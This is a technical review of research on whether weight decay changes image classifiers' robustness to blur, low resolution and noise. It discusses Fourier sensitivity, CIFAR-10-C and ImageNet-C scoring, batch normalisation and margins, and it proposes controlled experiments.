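Krishnamachari and colleagues did connect sensitivity to accuracy, by changing the sensitivity curve on purpose. They added a penalty to the training loss on the share of squared gradient outside a chosen band. For the low band on CIFAR-10, this meant everything above about 5 cycles. For the middle band, it meant everything outside roughly 5 to 11 cycles. They then tested ResNet50s on images from which they had removed all frequencies above a cutoff, and on images with a single wave of norm 4 added, averaging the accuracy over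 all waves:

| Network | Clean | Nothing above 11 cycles | Nothing above 7 | Nothing above 5 | Single waves added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 78.1% | 24.9% | 18.6% | 31.5% |
| Low band | 87.1% | 86.2% | 84.4% | 78.3% | 47.5% |
| Middle band | 90.6% | 86.3% | 71.5% | 46.2% | 54.3% |

All three networks had the same weight decay. The standard one still lost 70 percentage points of accuracy when the images contained no frequencies above 7 cycles, so it relied on fine detail despite an ordinary amount of decay.

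Moving the sensitivity to low frequencies made the network far more accurate on the filtered images but about 8 points less accurate on clean ones. It also raised the average accuracy under added waves, whereas Lu's explanation of the noise claim would suggest a decrease. However, the last column is only a rough guide to white noise, and high frequencies dominate the average because there are more of them. The low-band network's heat map still showed the highest errors at low frequencies, and the middle-band network had a higher average accuracy.

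## How corruption benchmarks separate blur from noise

Adding single waves to an image shows which frequencies a network is sensitive to, but Lu's blur and noise claims are about accuracy on degraded photographs. Two standard tests for this are ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 corruptions to the evaluation images of ImageNet and CIFAR-10:

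- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- Digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption has five severities. The published dataset, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), contains all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at every severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich also provide four extra corruptions for testing a method during development, including Gaussian blur and speckle noise, which is stronger on brighter pixels. They discourage training on the 15 main corruptions, because a network trained on them will appear more robust than it is.

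### Making the blurred and noisy images

YAMLE, a machine-learning software package, includes an adapted copy of the original code. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, its settings for images the size of CIFAR-10's are:

| Corruption | Method | Severity 1 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Add an independent bell-curve value to every pixel | Standard deviation 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Shot noise | Replace each pixel with a random photon count | 500 photons at full brightness | 50 photons |
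| Impulse noise | Turn random pixel values to 0 or 1 | 1% of values | 7% |
| Defocus blur | Average over a small disc | 84% of the weight on the centre pixel | Plain average of 3×3 pixels |
| Glass blur | Blur slightly, swap nearby pixels at random, blur again | One round of swaps | Two rounds |
| Motion blur | Average along a line | Standard deviation 1 pixel | 2.5 pixels |
| Zoom blur | Average with enlarged copies | Up to about 5% larger | Up to about 25% larger |

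The severity numbers only rank the images within one corruption. Severity 3 blur and severity 3 noise need not be equally strong.

Two blurs can also treat fine detail differently. At severity 5, the extra Gaussian blur has a standard deviation of 1 pixel. It keeps 29% of the amplitude of a wave with 8 cycles across the image and 1% of the finest stripes, at 16 cycles. The 3×3 average used for defocus blur keeps 33% at both frequencies and swaps light and dark at 16 cycles, so defocus blur is not a clean low-pass filter at this image size.

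The Gaussian noise isn't perfectly white either, because the code clips values below 0 or above 1, so noise can only darken a pure white patch. At a standard deviation of 0.10, clipping lowers the patch's average brightness by about 0.04, which is a low-frequency change.

Hendrycks and Dietterich saved ImageNet-C's images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so every noisy image also has some compression damage. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) warn in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that this can affect results, especially for high-frequency corruptions. They applied the corruptions in memory instead, as did Yin and colleagues for ImageNet.

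### Mean corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich score a network on each corruption by adding up its error rates at the five severities and dividing by the same sum for a baseline network:

CE = (sum of the network's errors) / (sum of the baseline's errors).

ImageNet-C divides a model's error on each corruption by AlexNet's error to get the corruption error (CE). This stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average CE over the 15 corruptions, expressed as a percentage, and lower is better.

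The mCE can't test Lu's claims, because a gain on blur can cancel a loss on noise. Suppose that a network without weight decay is the baseline, and that weight decay changes the errors as follows:

| Corruption | Error without decay | Error with decay | CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 20% | 16% | 80% |
| Noise | 40% | 48% | 120% |
| Average | 30% | 32% | 100% |

The mCE is 100%, the same as if weight decay had no effect, while the plain average of the errors suggests slight harm. If the same CEs applied to all four blurs and all three noises in the benchmark, and the other eight corruptions stayed at 100%, the mCE would be 98.7%. Weight decay would then seem slightly helpful, but only because the benchmark has more blurs than noises.

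Averages can hide differences like this. Two of Yin and colleagues' networks averaged 82.9% and 83.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, but one was 18 percentage points better on shot noise and the other was 10 points better on Gaussian blur. Studies also use different sets of corruptions. Yin and colleagues used 15, with speckle noise and Gaussian blur in place of Gaussian noise and frost, so their average doesn't include the type of noise in Lu's claim.

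The mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C can stay almost constant while robustness to particular types of corruption changes a lot. In *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021), one training method raised the mCE only from 82.4% to 83.5%, but the average error rose by 9 points on noise and 7 on blur, and fell by 4 on weather and 6 on digital corruptions.

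Differences in clean accuracy also complicate mCE comparisons. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that most of the improvement in mCE from AlexNet to ResNets came from better accuracy overall. They therefore define a relative CE, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing, so it measures the accuracy lost to corruption.

The two scores can disagree about weight decay. Lu's networks had clean errors of 8.0% without decay and 5.5% with it. If noise raised both errors to 30%, the networks would be equally accurate under that noise, but the one with decay would have lost 24.5 points of accuracy instead of 22.0, giving it a relative CE of 111%. A steeper decline under noise therefore doesn't by itself mean that weight decay makes a network worse at classifying noisy images.

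### The spectrum of a corruption

To characterize each corruption, Yin and colleagues subtracted the clean image from the corrupted one, took the Fourier transform of the difference, and averaged the magnitude of each frequency component over the CIFAR-10 validation images. Their published spectra are for severity 3.

They also calculated the share of the difference's energy at high frequencies, averaged over images and all five severities. A wave passes their high-frequency filter only if it completes at least 3 cycles both horizontally and vertically. That includes many medium-frequency waves and leaves out the finest vertical stripes, because these don't vary vertically. White noise has about 71% of its energy in this range (729 of 1,024 components).

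By this measure, noise and many of the blurs are high-frequency corruptions compared with photographs. But blur removes detail from the image, while noise adds new detail. Blurring the earlier row 9, 4, 3, 4 gives 6.5, 5, 3.5, 5, so the difference is −2.5, 1, 0.5, 1. Subtracting this difference from the original row sharpens it to 11.5, 3, 2.5, 3, with a stripe twice as high as before. The differences produced by blurring and sharpening have identical spectra, even though the two operations have opposite effects on detail.

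Blur also can't remove more power than the image has. In the earlier example of a 1/f² spectrum, the image had power 6.25 at 16 cycles, so blur could remove at most that much there, while the weaker noise added 25.

A low-pass network should cope better with both blur and white noise, so we can't use a corruption's share of high-frequency energy to predict that weight decay will help with one and hurt with the other.

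The benchmark's categories also don't fully separate corruptions that remove detail from those that add it. Mintun and colleagues found that, for the training methods they studied, glass blur behaved more like noise than like blur, probably because it moves pixels at random. An average over the blur category therefore mixes lost detail with scrambled detail, so Gaussian blur is a cleaner test of the claim about blur.

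### The fog-noise experiment

Even when two corruptions have the same spectrum, robustness to one may not carry over to the other. Yin and colleagues created "fog noise" by adding together waves with random strengths, chosen so that each frequency had the same typical strength as in the benchmark's fog. They trained a network on images with this noise and tested it on actual fog:

| Fog severity | Ordinary training | Training with fog noise |
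|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.1% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 94.8% | 87.3% |
| 3 | 94.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | 90.7% | 71.8% |
| 5 | 74.3% | 46.3% |

Training with fog noise made the network less accurate at every severity, even though the network became more robust to single low-frequency waves. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because low frequencies contain most of the information in photographs.

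The way the benchmark generates fog suggests another reason. In YAMLE's copy of the code, fog adds a cloudy pattern and then rescales the image, which at severity 5 cuts the contrast of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph to about 40% of its original value. Fog noise adds a random pattern without reducing contrast, so training on it doesn't prepare the network for low-contrast photographs. A spectrum of the average size of the change at each frequency can't show this, because it doesn't record how the change relates to the image.

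### Later benchmarks

Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar and CIFAR-10-C-bar to check whether gains on the original benchmarks extend to unfamiliar corruptions. They made 30 new corruptions and chose the 10 least like the old ones, as measured by the features of a trained network. They also kept the overall difficulty about the same for a network with ordinary training.

ImageNet-C-bar's most useful additions for testing Lu's claims are its non-white noises. These include brown noise, which is strongest at low frequencies, as photographs are, and noise of a single frequency. If weight decay makes a network rely too heavily on low frequencies, as Lu argues, brown noise should harm it more than white noise of the same strength.

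Robustness to one kind of noise doesn't guarantee robustness to another. Mintun and colleagues tested Patch Gaussian, a method that adds Gaussian noise to square patches of the training images. On CIFAR-10-C-bar, it cut the error on a corruption resembling impulse noise from 42.9% to 9.0%, but the error on brown noise rose from 27.2% to 30.1%.

In *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) made blur more realistic by using the distance of each part of a scene from the camera. Their focus blur keeps either the near or the far part sharp, and in their motion blur, distant objects move less. For photographs without distance measurements, such as ImageNet's, a separate network estimates the distances. Where a corruption had a counterpart in the original benchmark, they matched its severity levels to the counterpart's using SSIM, a score of how similar two images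 look.

These blurs have no single frequency response, because their strength varies across the image. If only the background is out of focus, a network could still recognise an animal from its fur. Kar and colleagues also added two kinds of camera noise, one of which darkens the image first and so combines noise with a loss of signal. Their benchmark is better for predicting performance with real cameras than for isolating the effect of frequency.

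Researchers now often use all three benchmarks together, but the averages remain a problem. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests its methods on all three and reports most results as one average per benchmark.

### Testing low resolution

CIFAR-10-C tests low resolution only mildly. Its pixelation shrinks an image and enlarges it again, but even at severity 5 the image shrinks only from 32 pixels wide to 20, so stronger tests need a separate protocol.

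*LR0.FM* (2025), a low-resolution benchmark for large pre-trained models, shrinks images to 16, 32, 64 or 128 pixels square with bicubic interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a smooth weighted average of nearby pixels. The images then go through each model's usual preprocessing. For CIFAR-10, a researcher could shrink the images to 24, 16, 12 and 8 pixels and enlarge them back to 32. Without the enlargement, the test would also measure the effect of object size, because shrinking to 16 or 8 pixels halves or quarters the size of the objects in pixels.

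The method of enlargement matters because repeating each pixel creates blocks whose sharp edges add high frequencies. If a 16-pixel image contains a wave with 4 cycles, repeating every pixel to make 32 adds a second wave with 12 cycles and about 40% of the first wave's height. A low-pass network might then do better because it ignores the block edges, not because it copes with missing detail. *Super-resolution as Spatial Downscaling* (2026), a study of satellite images, compares repeated pixels with bicubic enlargement at the same final size, and adds a sharpened version to check whether sharpness alone improves results. Testing the claim about blur requires at least the first of these comparisons.

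*LR0.FM* points out that a model performing near chance can seem very robust because it has almost no accuracy to lose. With ten classes, a network that falls from 12% to 10% keeps 83% of its accuracy, while one that falls from 90% to 60% keeps only 67%, even though the second is far more accurate at either resolution.

### An experiment to test the claim

A test of Lu's claims should start with a range of decay strengths, since comparing one strength with none can't show whether the effect grows steadily. Godfrey and colleagues varied decay strength to measure frequency sensitivity. *On What We Can Learn from Low-Resolution Data* (2026) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with 12 strengths from 0.001 to 2.5 and five random seeds for each. A vision transformer was much more sensitive to decay strength than a convolutional network, so each architecture needs its own range.

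The networks being compared need to have matching accuracy on clean images, or a generally better network could be mistaken for a more robust one. Clean accuracy usually rises with weight decay, then falls when the decay becomes too strong, so some decay strength past the peak should give about the same accuracy as no decay. Comparing those two networks is better than stopping the more accurate one early, because training time also affects which frequencies a network has learned. Yang and colleagues also found that the early layers' features withstand corruption best early in training, so testing every network at several points during training would help.

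Comparing two kinds of network requires training each with several seeds. Over ten runs of the same CIFAR-10 network, Mintun and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points in the average error on CIFAR-10-C. The difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.85 points through chance alone. With five runs of each kind, the standard deviation of the difference between their means falls to about 0.4 points. Scores on individual corruptions may vary more than the average does.

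The results should show accuracy at each severity, separately for Gaussian blur, low resolution and Gaussian noise. Each curve should start with accuracy on clean images, so that readers can also see how far accuracy falls.

Finally, testing with noise limited to chosen frequency bands would help explain any effect of white noise. Yin and colleagues made such noise by filtering white noise and rescaling it to a fixed norm, which makes the noise in narrow bands very intense. For example, putting all the energy of white noise into the 49 components with at most 4 cycles gives each component about 21 times its usual power. The experiment should therefore also include filtered noise without rescaling, to show how much damage each frequency band of ordinary white noise does.

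The competing explanations predict different results as weight decay increases, at matched clean accuracy:

| Explanation | White noise | Low-frequency part only | High-frequency part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear theory | Less damage | Little change | Less damage |
| Over-reliance on low frequencies (Lu) | More damage | More damage | Little change or less damage |
| Nonlinear steps turn fine noise into coarse errors | More damage | Little change | More damage |

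If weight decay made white noise more damaging but did not make either part of the noise more damaging on its own, the cause would probably be an interaction between frequencies. Repeating the experiment without batch normalisation would show whether the result depends on it.

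## How networks trained with weight decay fare under low resolution, blur and noise

Lu tested the blur and noise claims on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. On low-resolution images, the network with weight decay was more than 6 percentage points more accurate than the one without. Under Gaussian noise, the network with weight decay lost accuracy faster. Lu presents both results as curves without tables and reports no repeated runs or error bars. Lu did not test on CIFAR-10-C or test blur separately, although the abstract describes the low-resolution result as an advantage in "blurred scenarios".

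The 6-point advantage is hard to interpret because the network with weight decay was already 2.4 points more accurate on clean images. Weight decay made the network more robust if robustness means losing fewer percentage points of accuracy at low resolution. But the gap would also grow if low resolution multiplied both networks' error rates by the same factor. The clean errors were 8.0% and 5.5%, and multiplying them by about 2.5 gives 19.7% and 13.7%, a 6-point gap. A network that is better at classifying images could therefore produce Lu's result without any special tolerance for missing detail.

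### Removing fine detail

In *Absum*, Kanai, Ida and colleagues (2019) made a similar comparison while testing a new training penalty. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, they trained ResNet-18s with the same momentum, starting learning rate and batch size as Lu, but for 350 epochs instead of 50. For MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), they used a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. They ran each setting once.

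One of their tests deletes all frequencies above a cutoff. They call it a "High-Frequency attack", but it only removes high frequencies, so it is closer to blur than to noise. Another test adds a single wave to each image, as in a Fourier heat map, and averages the accuracy over all the waves. In this table, each cell gives the accuracy without weight decay and then with it:

| Images | Clean | High frequencies removed | Single waves added |
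|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.5%, 94.7% | 47.5%, 52.8% | 66.6%, 69.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9%, 67.1% | 31.8%, 36.2% | 39.5%, 43.0% |
| SVHN | 96.2%, 96.4% | 11.1%, 28.1% | 90.7%, 91.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.4%, 87.0% | 84.0%, 83.9% | 72.8%, 83.1% |
| MNIST | 99.2%, 99.1% | 99.0%, 99.0% | 98.4%, 98.6% |

The CIFAR-10 row agrees with Lu's low-resolution result. Weight decay raised accuracy by 1.2 points on clean images and by 5.4 points on filtered ones. On SVHN, the two networks were almost equally accurate on clean images, so better classification in general can't explain the 17-point gap on filtered images. But both did very badly on filtered images. About 20% of SVHN's labels are the digit 1, so always predicting "1" would have been more accurate than the network without weight decay. On Fashion-MNIST, weight decay reduced the accuracy lost to filtering from 5.3 points to 3.1 but did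 not make the network more accurate on filtered images.

Much of the difference in the CIFAR-100 row is probably chance, although it looks like the best evidence for the blur claim because the network with weight decay was worse on clean images and better on filtered ones. That network's decay strength was only 0.000001, which, with no gradient from the loss, would shrink the weights by at most about 6% over the whole of training. Such a weak penalty seems unlikely to lower clean accuracy by 4.9 points. Kanai and colleagues also tried nine decay strengths on each dataset and kept the one with the best average accuracy under single waves, which gives weight decay an advantage over a single run without it. This is less of a concern for CIFAR-10, where the strength they kept, 0.0001, was also the best for clean accuracy.

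The filter may also have been stricter than its description suggests. As described, it keeps every frequency within 16 cycles of zero, about 78% of the components of a 32-pixel image, and removes only the finest diagonal detail. Yet it cut the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network without weight decay to 47.5%, while Krishnamachari and colleagues' standard network still reached 78.1% on images with nothing above 11 cycles.

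These results make the blur claim more plausible for photographs. They don't show how much of the benefit would remain if the networks had been equally accurate on clean images and the researchers had repeated each run.

### Adding noise

Weight decay raised the average accuracy under single waves on all five datasets. On CIFAR-10, the added waves lowered accuracy by 26.9 points without weight decay and 25.6 with it. Like a Fourier heat map, though, these averages can't predict accuracy under white noise.

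Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, tested Gaussian noise directly. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 pixels wide to 56 or 84, and trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers. Some of the networks had batch normalisation on one hidden layer, and the others had none. The noise had the same variance as the clean images, and the researchers added it before enlarging them. Each cell again gives the accuracy without weight decay and then with it:

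| Image width | Batch normalisation | Clean | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | No | 98.2%, 97.6% | 93.8%, 95.9% |
| 56 | Yes | 98.2%, 96.2% | 79.3%, 90.2% |
| 84 | No | 98.3%, 97.0% | 94.3%, 95.7% |
| 84 | Yes | 98.3%, 93.3% | 80.5%, 87.7% |

Weight decay made all four networks less accurate on clean digits and more accurate on noisy ones. In the batch-normalised network for 56-pixel images, noise lowered accuracy by 18.9 points without weight decay and by 6.0 points with it. The standard errors for accuracy under noise are at most 0.6 points, so chance can't explain these differences.

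This is the opposite of what Lu found and agrees with the linear model's prediction, but the two experiments differ in several ways. Galloway and colleagues used decay strengths of 0.01 and 0.0225, 10 and 22 times Lu's. Their networks had no convolutions, and handwritten digits contain much less fine texture than photographs. They also normalised one layer at most, so weight decay could still make the network's output less steep by shrinking the other layers, whereas Lu's ResNet-18 has batch normalisation after every convolution. Galloway and colleagues' results show that the noise claim is not a general rule, but Lu's network could still be an exception.

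Two other comparisons are less direct. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that weight decay made a network's explanation maps more stable under random noise. These maps use the gradient to mark the pixels that most affect the output, so the result is about the gradient, not accuracy. *Effect of Various Regularizers on Model Complexities of Neural Networks* (2019) compares an L2 penalty with several other regularisers when the training images are noisy. Test accuracy was the same for all of them except at the highest of five noise levels. But those networks, unlike Lu's, could learn to handle noise during training.

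*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) may already contain the data for a far better test of Lu's claims than a single pair of networks provides. It describes CIFAR-10 networks trained with and without weight decay, using three optimisers and five random seeds, and tested on CIFAR-10-C. The test would involve splitting those results by decay strength and type of corruption.

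### Lost features and corrupted low frequencies

Kanai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results bear on both parts of Lu's explanation for the noise result, the loss of redundant features and the over-reliance on low frequencies. They include two other training methods:

- Absum, their new method, penalises the absolute value of the sum of each kernel's weights.
- The spectral norm constraint caps each layer's spectral norm, so no frequency can pass through a convolution with more than a set amplification.

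| Training | Clean | Only low frequencies | Only high frequencies | Single waves, average | Single waves, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 93.5% | 47.5% | 28.2% | 66.6% | 11.7% |
| Weight decay | 94.7% | 52.8% | 19.9% | 69.1% | 11.4% |
| Absum | 89.7% | 64.5% | 28.8% | 79.1% | 53.9% |
| Spectral norm constraint | 88.4% | 82.1% | 12.9% | 85.6% | 74.0% |

Weight decay reduced accuracy on images with only high frequencies from 28.2% to 19.9%, where guessing would give 10%. The network had become worse at using fine detail alone. This supports the idea that features are lost, and it would also be expected if weight decay acts as a low-pass filter.

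However, losing features doesn't necessarily make a network fragile. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) describes a small CIFAR-10 network in which strong weight decay on the first and last layers eliminated about 72% of the 64 first-layer filters. Under adversarial attack, its accuracy was only 5.6 percentage points lower than that of a much larger network, which scored 45.8%. Training on attacked images probably accounts for most of the robustness of both networks, but having few filters did not prevent it.

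The other part of Lu's explanation is less convincing. White noise does the least damage relative to the signal at low frequencies, so a network that relies on them should be fairly well protected. Kanai and colleagues also found that weight decay left their network most vulnerable at high frequencies. The adversarial perturbations that fooled it had most of their power there, and it was sensitive to a wave with 15 cycles in each direction, close to the finest diagonal pattern that fits on the image.

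The network with the spectral norm constraint fits Lu's description much better. It did well on low frequencies alone and barely beat guessing on high frequencies alone, and adversarial perturbations against it were concentrated at low frequencies. It still did best when waves were added, both on average and for the most damaging wave. High frequencies dominate the average, but not the worst case. These results suggest that relying on low frequencies does not make a network brittle. However, this network's clean accuracy was 5 points below that of the network without a penalty.

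The Absum result is another reason not to judge a network by its kernels alone. The sum of a kernel's weights is its response at frequency zero, so Absum suppresses the lowest frequency and leaves the others free, which looks like the reverse of low-pass filtering. Kanai and colleagues chose this penalty because the values entering a convolution after a ReLU are never negative, and a kernel with a large sum amplifies such inputs most. When only low frequencies remained in the input, the network trained with Absum performed much better than the one trained with weight decay. A measure computed only from kernels, such as SSR, would not have predicted this.

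Adding only the low-frequency part of white noise, as in the experiment outlined earlier, would test Lu's explanation directly.

### Batch statistics that no longer fit

Batch normalisation may cause problems under noise. During training, it uses the mean and variance of the current batch of images, but at test time it normally uses averages stored during training. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) points out that this assumes test images come from the same distribution as training images. Noise breaks the assumption by increasing the variance of each channel and, after a ReLU, also changing the mean.

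Galloway and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with and without batch normalisation to measure its effect on robustness to noise. In a 13-layer VGG, batch normalisation raised accuracy on clean images from 91.7% to 93.0%, but lowered accuracy under CIFAR-10-C's Gaussian noise from 64.5% to 43.6%. Accuracy under zoom blur did not change measurably. This combination of higher clean accuracy and much lower accuracy under noise is rather similar to the result for Lu's network with weight decay. In a 28-layer residual network, replacing all but one of the batch normalisation layers with a different initialisation method raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 51.2% to 63.3%.

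The effect doesn't appear in every network. Among pre-trained ImageNet networks, batch normalisation made little difference under noise in two VGGs and helped in two others. In VGG16, for example, the correct class was among the network's top five answers for 65.4% of noisy images with batch normalisation and 60.7% without it. The comparisons also don't separate the effect of the stored statistics from the effects of other changes that batch normalisation makes during training.

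Both of Lu's networks presumably had batch normalisation, so batch normalisation could explain the noise result only if weight decay made the mismatch worse. Weight decay could do this by changing a kernel's shape, but not by shrinking the kernel, because shrinking reduces the variance from the image and from the noise by the same factor. In the earlier example, photographs have power 1,600 at 1 cycle and 6.25 at 16 cycles. Adding white noise with power 25 raises the output variance by under 2% for a kernel that passes only the coarse wave. For a kernel that passes only the fine wave, the variance rises fivefold, so values leave the normalisation step more than twice as spread out as in training.

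Low-pass kernels are therefore less affected by the mismatch, at least in the first layer, so weight decay should reduce the mismatch if it makes those kernels low-pass. This explanation of the noise result conflicts with Lu's filter claim, unless the mismatch comes mainly from later layers. In Galloway and colleagues' digit experiments, weight decay also helped the batch-normalised networks more than the others, although it lowered their clean accuracy by more as well.

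This explanation can be tested without retraining. We could run noisy images through each of Lu's networks, replace the stored means and variances with values computed from those images, and measure accuracy again. If accuracy then fell no faster in the network with weight decay than in the other, the old statistics were responsible for its faster decline.

### Effective learning rate

In normalised layers, weight decay works largely by keeping the effective learning rate from falling. A network trained with weight decay may therefore handle noise differently from one trained without it, for reasons unrelated to a penalty on high frequencies.

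Galloway and colleagues' results give some indirect evidence against this. They trained an 8-layer VGG with batch normalisation for 150 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01, and its accuracy under noise was about 73%. When they started at 0.1, lowered the rate twice and trained for up to 350 epochs, accuracy was about 77%. The same VGG's accuracy without batch normalisation also improved with the longer schedule, from about 79% to 82%, although its starting rate stayed at 0.01. Since the higher rate came with longer training, we can't separate their effects, but we see no sign that a higher rate seriously harms accuracy under noise.

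A cleaner test would repeat Zhang and colleagues' rescaling experiment on CIFAR-10, to match the effective learning rate without weight decay, and then add noise. If the rescaled network declined as quickly as the one with weight decay, the effective learning rate would be enough to explain Lu's result.

### Distance from the decision boundary

White noise with standard deviation σ pushes an image across a flat class boundary with probability Φ(−d/σ), where d is the image's distance from the boundary, called the margin, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.1, an image with a margin of 0.2 crosses about 2% of the time, while one with a margin of 0.1 crosses about 16% of the time. A network could therefore be more accurate than another on clean images and still lose accuracy faster under noise, if more of its correctly classified images have small margins.

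Weight decay can change the margin by changing which images influence training. Galloway and colleagues explain this for a linear classifier with two classes, whose loss for a correctly classified image is

log(1 + e^(−‖w‖d)).

The slope of this loss determines how strongly the image influences the boundary. If ‖w‖ is 10, an image at distance 0.1 has about 5,900 times as much influence as one at distance 1, so the nearest images determine where the boundary goes. If weight decay holds ‖w‖ at 0.1, the nearer image has only about 5% more influence. Training then places the boundary far from the images as a whole, even if this leaves a few on the wrong side.

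This account fits the digit experiments, in which weight decay lowered clean accuracy but made the remaining correct answers more robust. Galloway and colleagues also tested this account with adversarial attacks on a single-layer model. When they enlarged the digits from 28 to 112 pixels wide, the model without weight decay kept only about a tenth of its accuracy under attack. With a decay strength of 0.05, accuracy under attack was the same as for the small images, and clean accuracy was about 1% lower in relative terms.

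The expected effect in Lu's network is less clear. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) lists weight decay among methods that indirectly make a network less sensitive to changes in its input. But the margin is roughly the gap between the outputs for the top two classes divided by the slope of that gap. Weight decay on the final layer, which has no batch normalisation after it, shrinks both the gap and its slope, so the margin could grow, shrink or stay the same.

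We could estimate the margins by taking clean images that both networks classify correctly and finding the smallest change to each image that makes each network misclassify it. If the margins were smaller with weight decay, and the formula above predicted the extra errors under noise, the margin explanation would be right. The spatial frequencies of those changes would then show whether the boundary had moved closer to the images along coarse patterns, as Lu's explanation requires, or along fine ones.

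### Chance

The difference under noise may also be due to chance variation between the networks that Lu trained. Galloway and colleagues trained their 28-layer residual network with batch normalisation five times, and its mean accuracy under CIFAR-10-C's Gaussian noise was 51.2%, with a standard error of 2.7 points. That implies a standard deviation of about 6 points between runs, so the difference between two runs with the same settings would have a standard deviation of about 8.5 points. Clean accuracy varied by only about 0.2 points, so consistent accuracy on clean images doesn't guarantee the same under noise.

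*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports a similar pattern for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, using a training method designed to improve robustness. Across eight random seeds, accuracy ranged from 68.2% to 68.5% on clean images and from 34.2% to 37.6% on ImageNet-C. The ImageNet-C figures are averages over many corruptions, so accuracy under a single type of noise could vary more between seeds.

Lu's low-resolution result is less likely to be due to chance, because Kanai and colleagues found differences in the same direction on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The comparisons with digits and single waves point in the opposite direction from Lu's noise result. Repeating Lu's experiment with new seeds would settle whether the effect is real, but a few runs might not be enough. If Lu's ResNet-18 varies as much between runs as Galloway and colleagues' residual network, a 5-point difference under noise would need about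 twelve runs of each kind to be twice its standard error.

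## Other networks with a low-frequency preference

Lu blames the damage from noise on a low-frequency preference, so noise should do the same damage to networks that acquired this preference without weight decay. Researchers have produced such networks by training on noisy or adversarial images, filtering the input, adding averaging layers, or penalising the response to fine detail. Most of these networks handle noise better than ordinary networks or about as well, and their main weakness is fog and low contrast. The exceptions are two adversarially trained networks that did much worse under Gaussian noise.

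### Noise training, adversarial training and low-pass filtering

Yin and colleagues trained the same type of residual network on CIFAR-10 in several ways. Besides ordinary training, they trained one version on images with added Gaussian noise and another on adversarial images. They also put a fixed low-pass filter in front of a network, during both training and testing, which removed every wave with more than 7 cycles in either direction. These are the accuracies, averaged over the five severities of each corruption:

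| Test images | Ordinary | Noise-trained | Adversarially trained | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 92.4% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 74.5% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 83.1% | 68.8% | 60.0% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% | 89.3% |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 77.2% | 80.5% | 86.1% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 81.9% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 69.2% |

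All three methods improved accuracy under noise and reduced it in fog and at low contrast. The filter also improved accuracy on all five types of blur in the benchmark, while noise training improved it on some and reduced it on others. Yin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which adversarial training reduced accuracy at low contrast much more, from 85.7% to 55.3% at the highest severity.

This trade-off differs from Lu's because here a low-frequency preference improves robustness to both noise and blur, which mostly affect high frequencies, but reduces robustness to corruptions that affect low frequencies.

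The low-pass filter is the best test of Lu's explanation. The noise-trained network had already seen noise in training, so its success under noise is weak evidence about the role of frequency. Adversarial training has a similar problem because it also exposes a network to small disturbances. The filtered network trained on undisturbed images and never received the high frequencies. It was still 6.8 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary network under shot noise, though 3.9 points less accurate on clean images.

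Yin and colleagues repeated the comparison on ImageNet, where they included Gaussian noise. A filter that kept only waves with up to 22 cycles in each direction raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 49.0% but lowered clean accuracy from 76.2% to 70.8%. A mild high-pass filter, which removed the average brightness and all exactly horizontal or vertical waves, instead lowered accuracy under Gaussian noise to 39.8% and raised accuracy in fog from 57.2% to 64.6%.

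The benefit of the low-pass filter is surprisingly small, though. It removes 96% of the frequencies in an ImageNet photograph, and therefore about 96% of the power of white noise, yet the filtered network still lost 22 points of accuracy under Gaussian noise. Some of this loss may come from clipping, which reduces the contrast of very noisy images. The rest suggests that a network confined to low frequencies is quite sensitive to the noise that remains, as Lu argues. The filtered network was still more accurate than the ordinary network, which received all the noise.

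### Noise at the lowest frequencies

Yin and colleagues' Fourier heat maps show a similar weakness in the noise-trained and adversarially trained networks. Adding a high-frequency wave caused far fewer errors in these networks than in the ordinary network, but adding a wave of the very lowest frequencies caused slightly more.

Yin and colleagues then added random noise from a chosen frequency band, always with a norm of 8. When the noise contained only waves with at most one cycle in each direction, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the other two. With high-frequency noise, the other two networks did far better.

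So training that makes a network rely on low frequencies can also make it more vulnerable to low-frequency noise, which supports one step in Lu's argument. But the test makes this weakness look more important than it is under white noise. The lowest band contains only 9 of the 1,024 components, so white noise with the same norm would put less than 1% of its power there. Under white noise, the networks gain much more at high frequencies than they lose at low ones.

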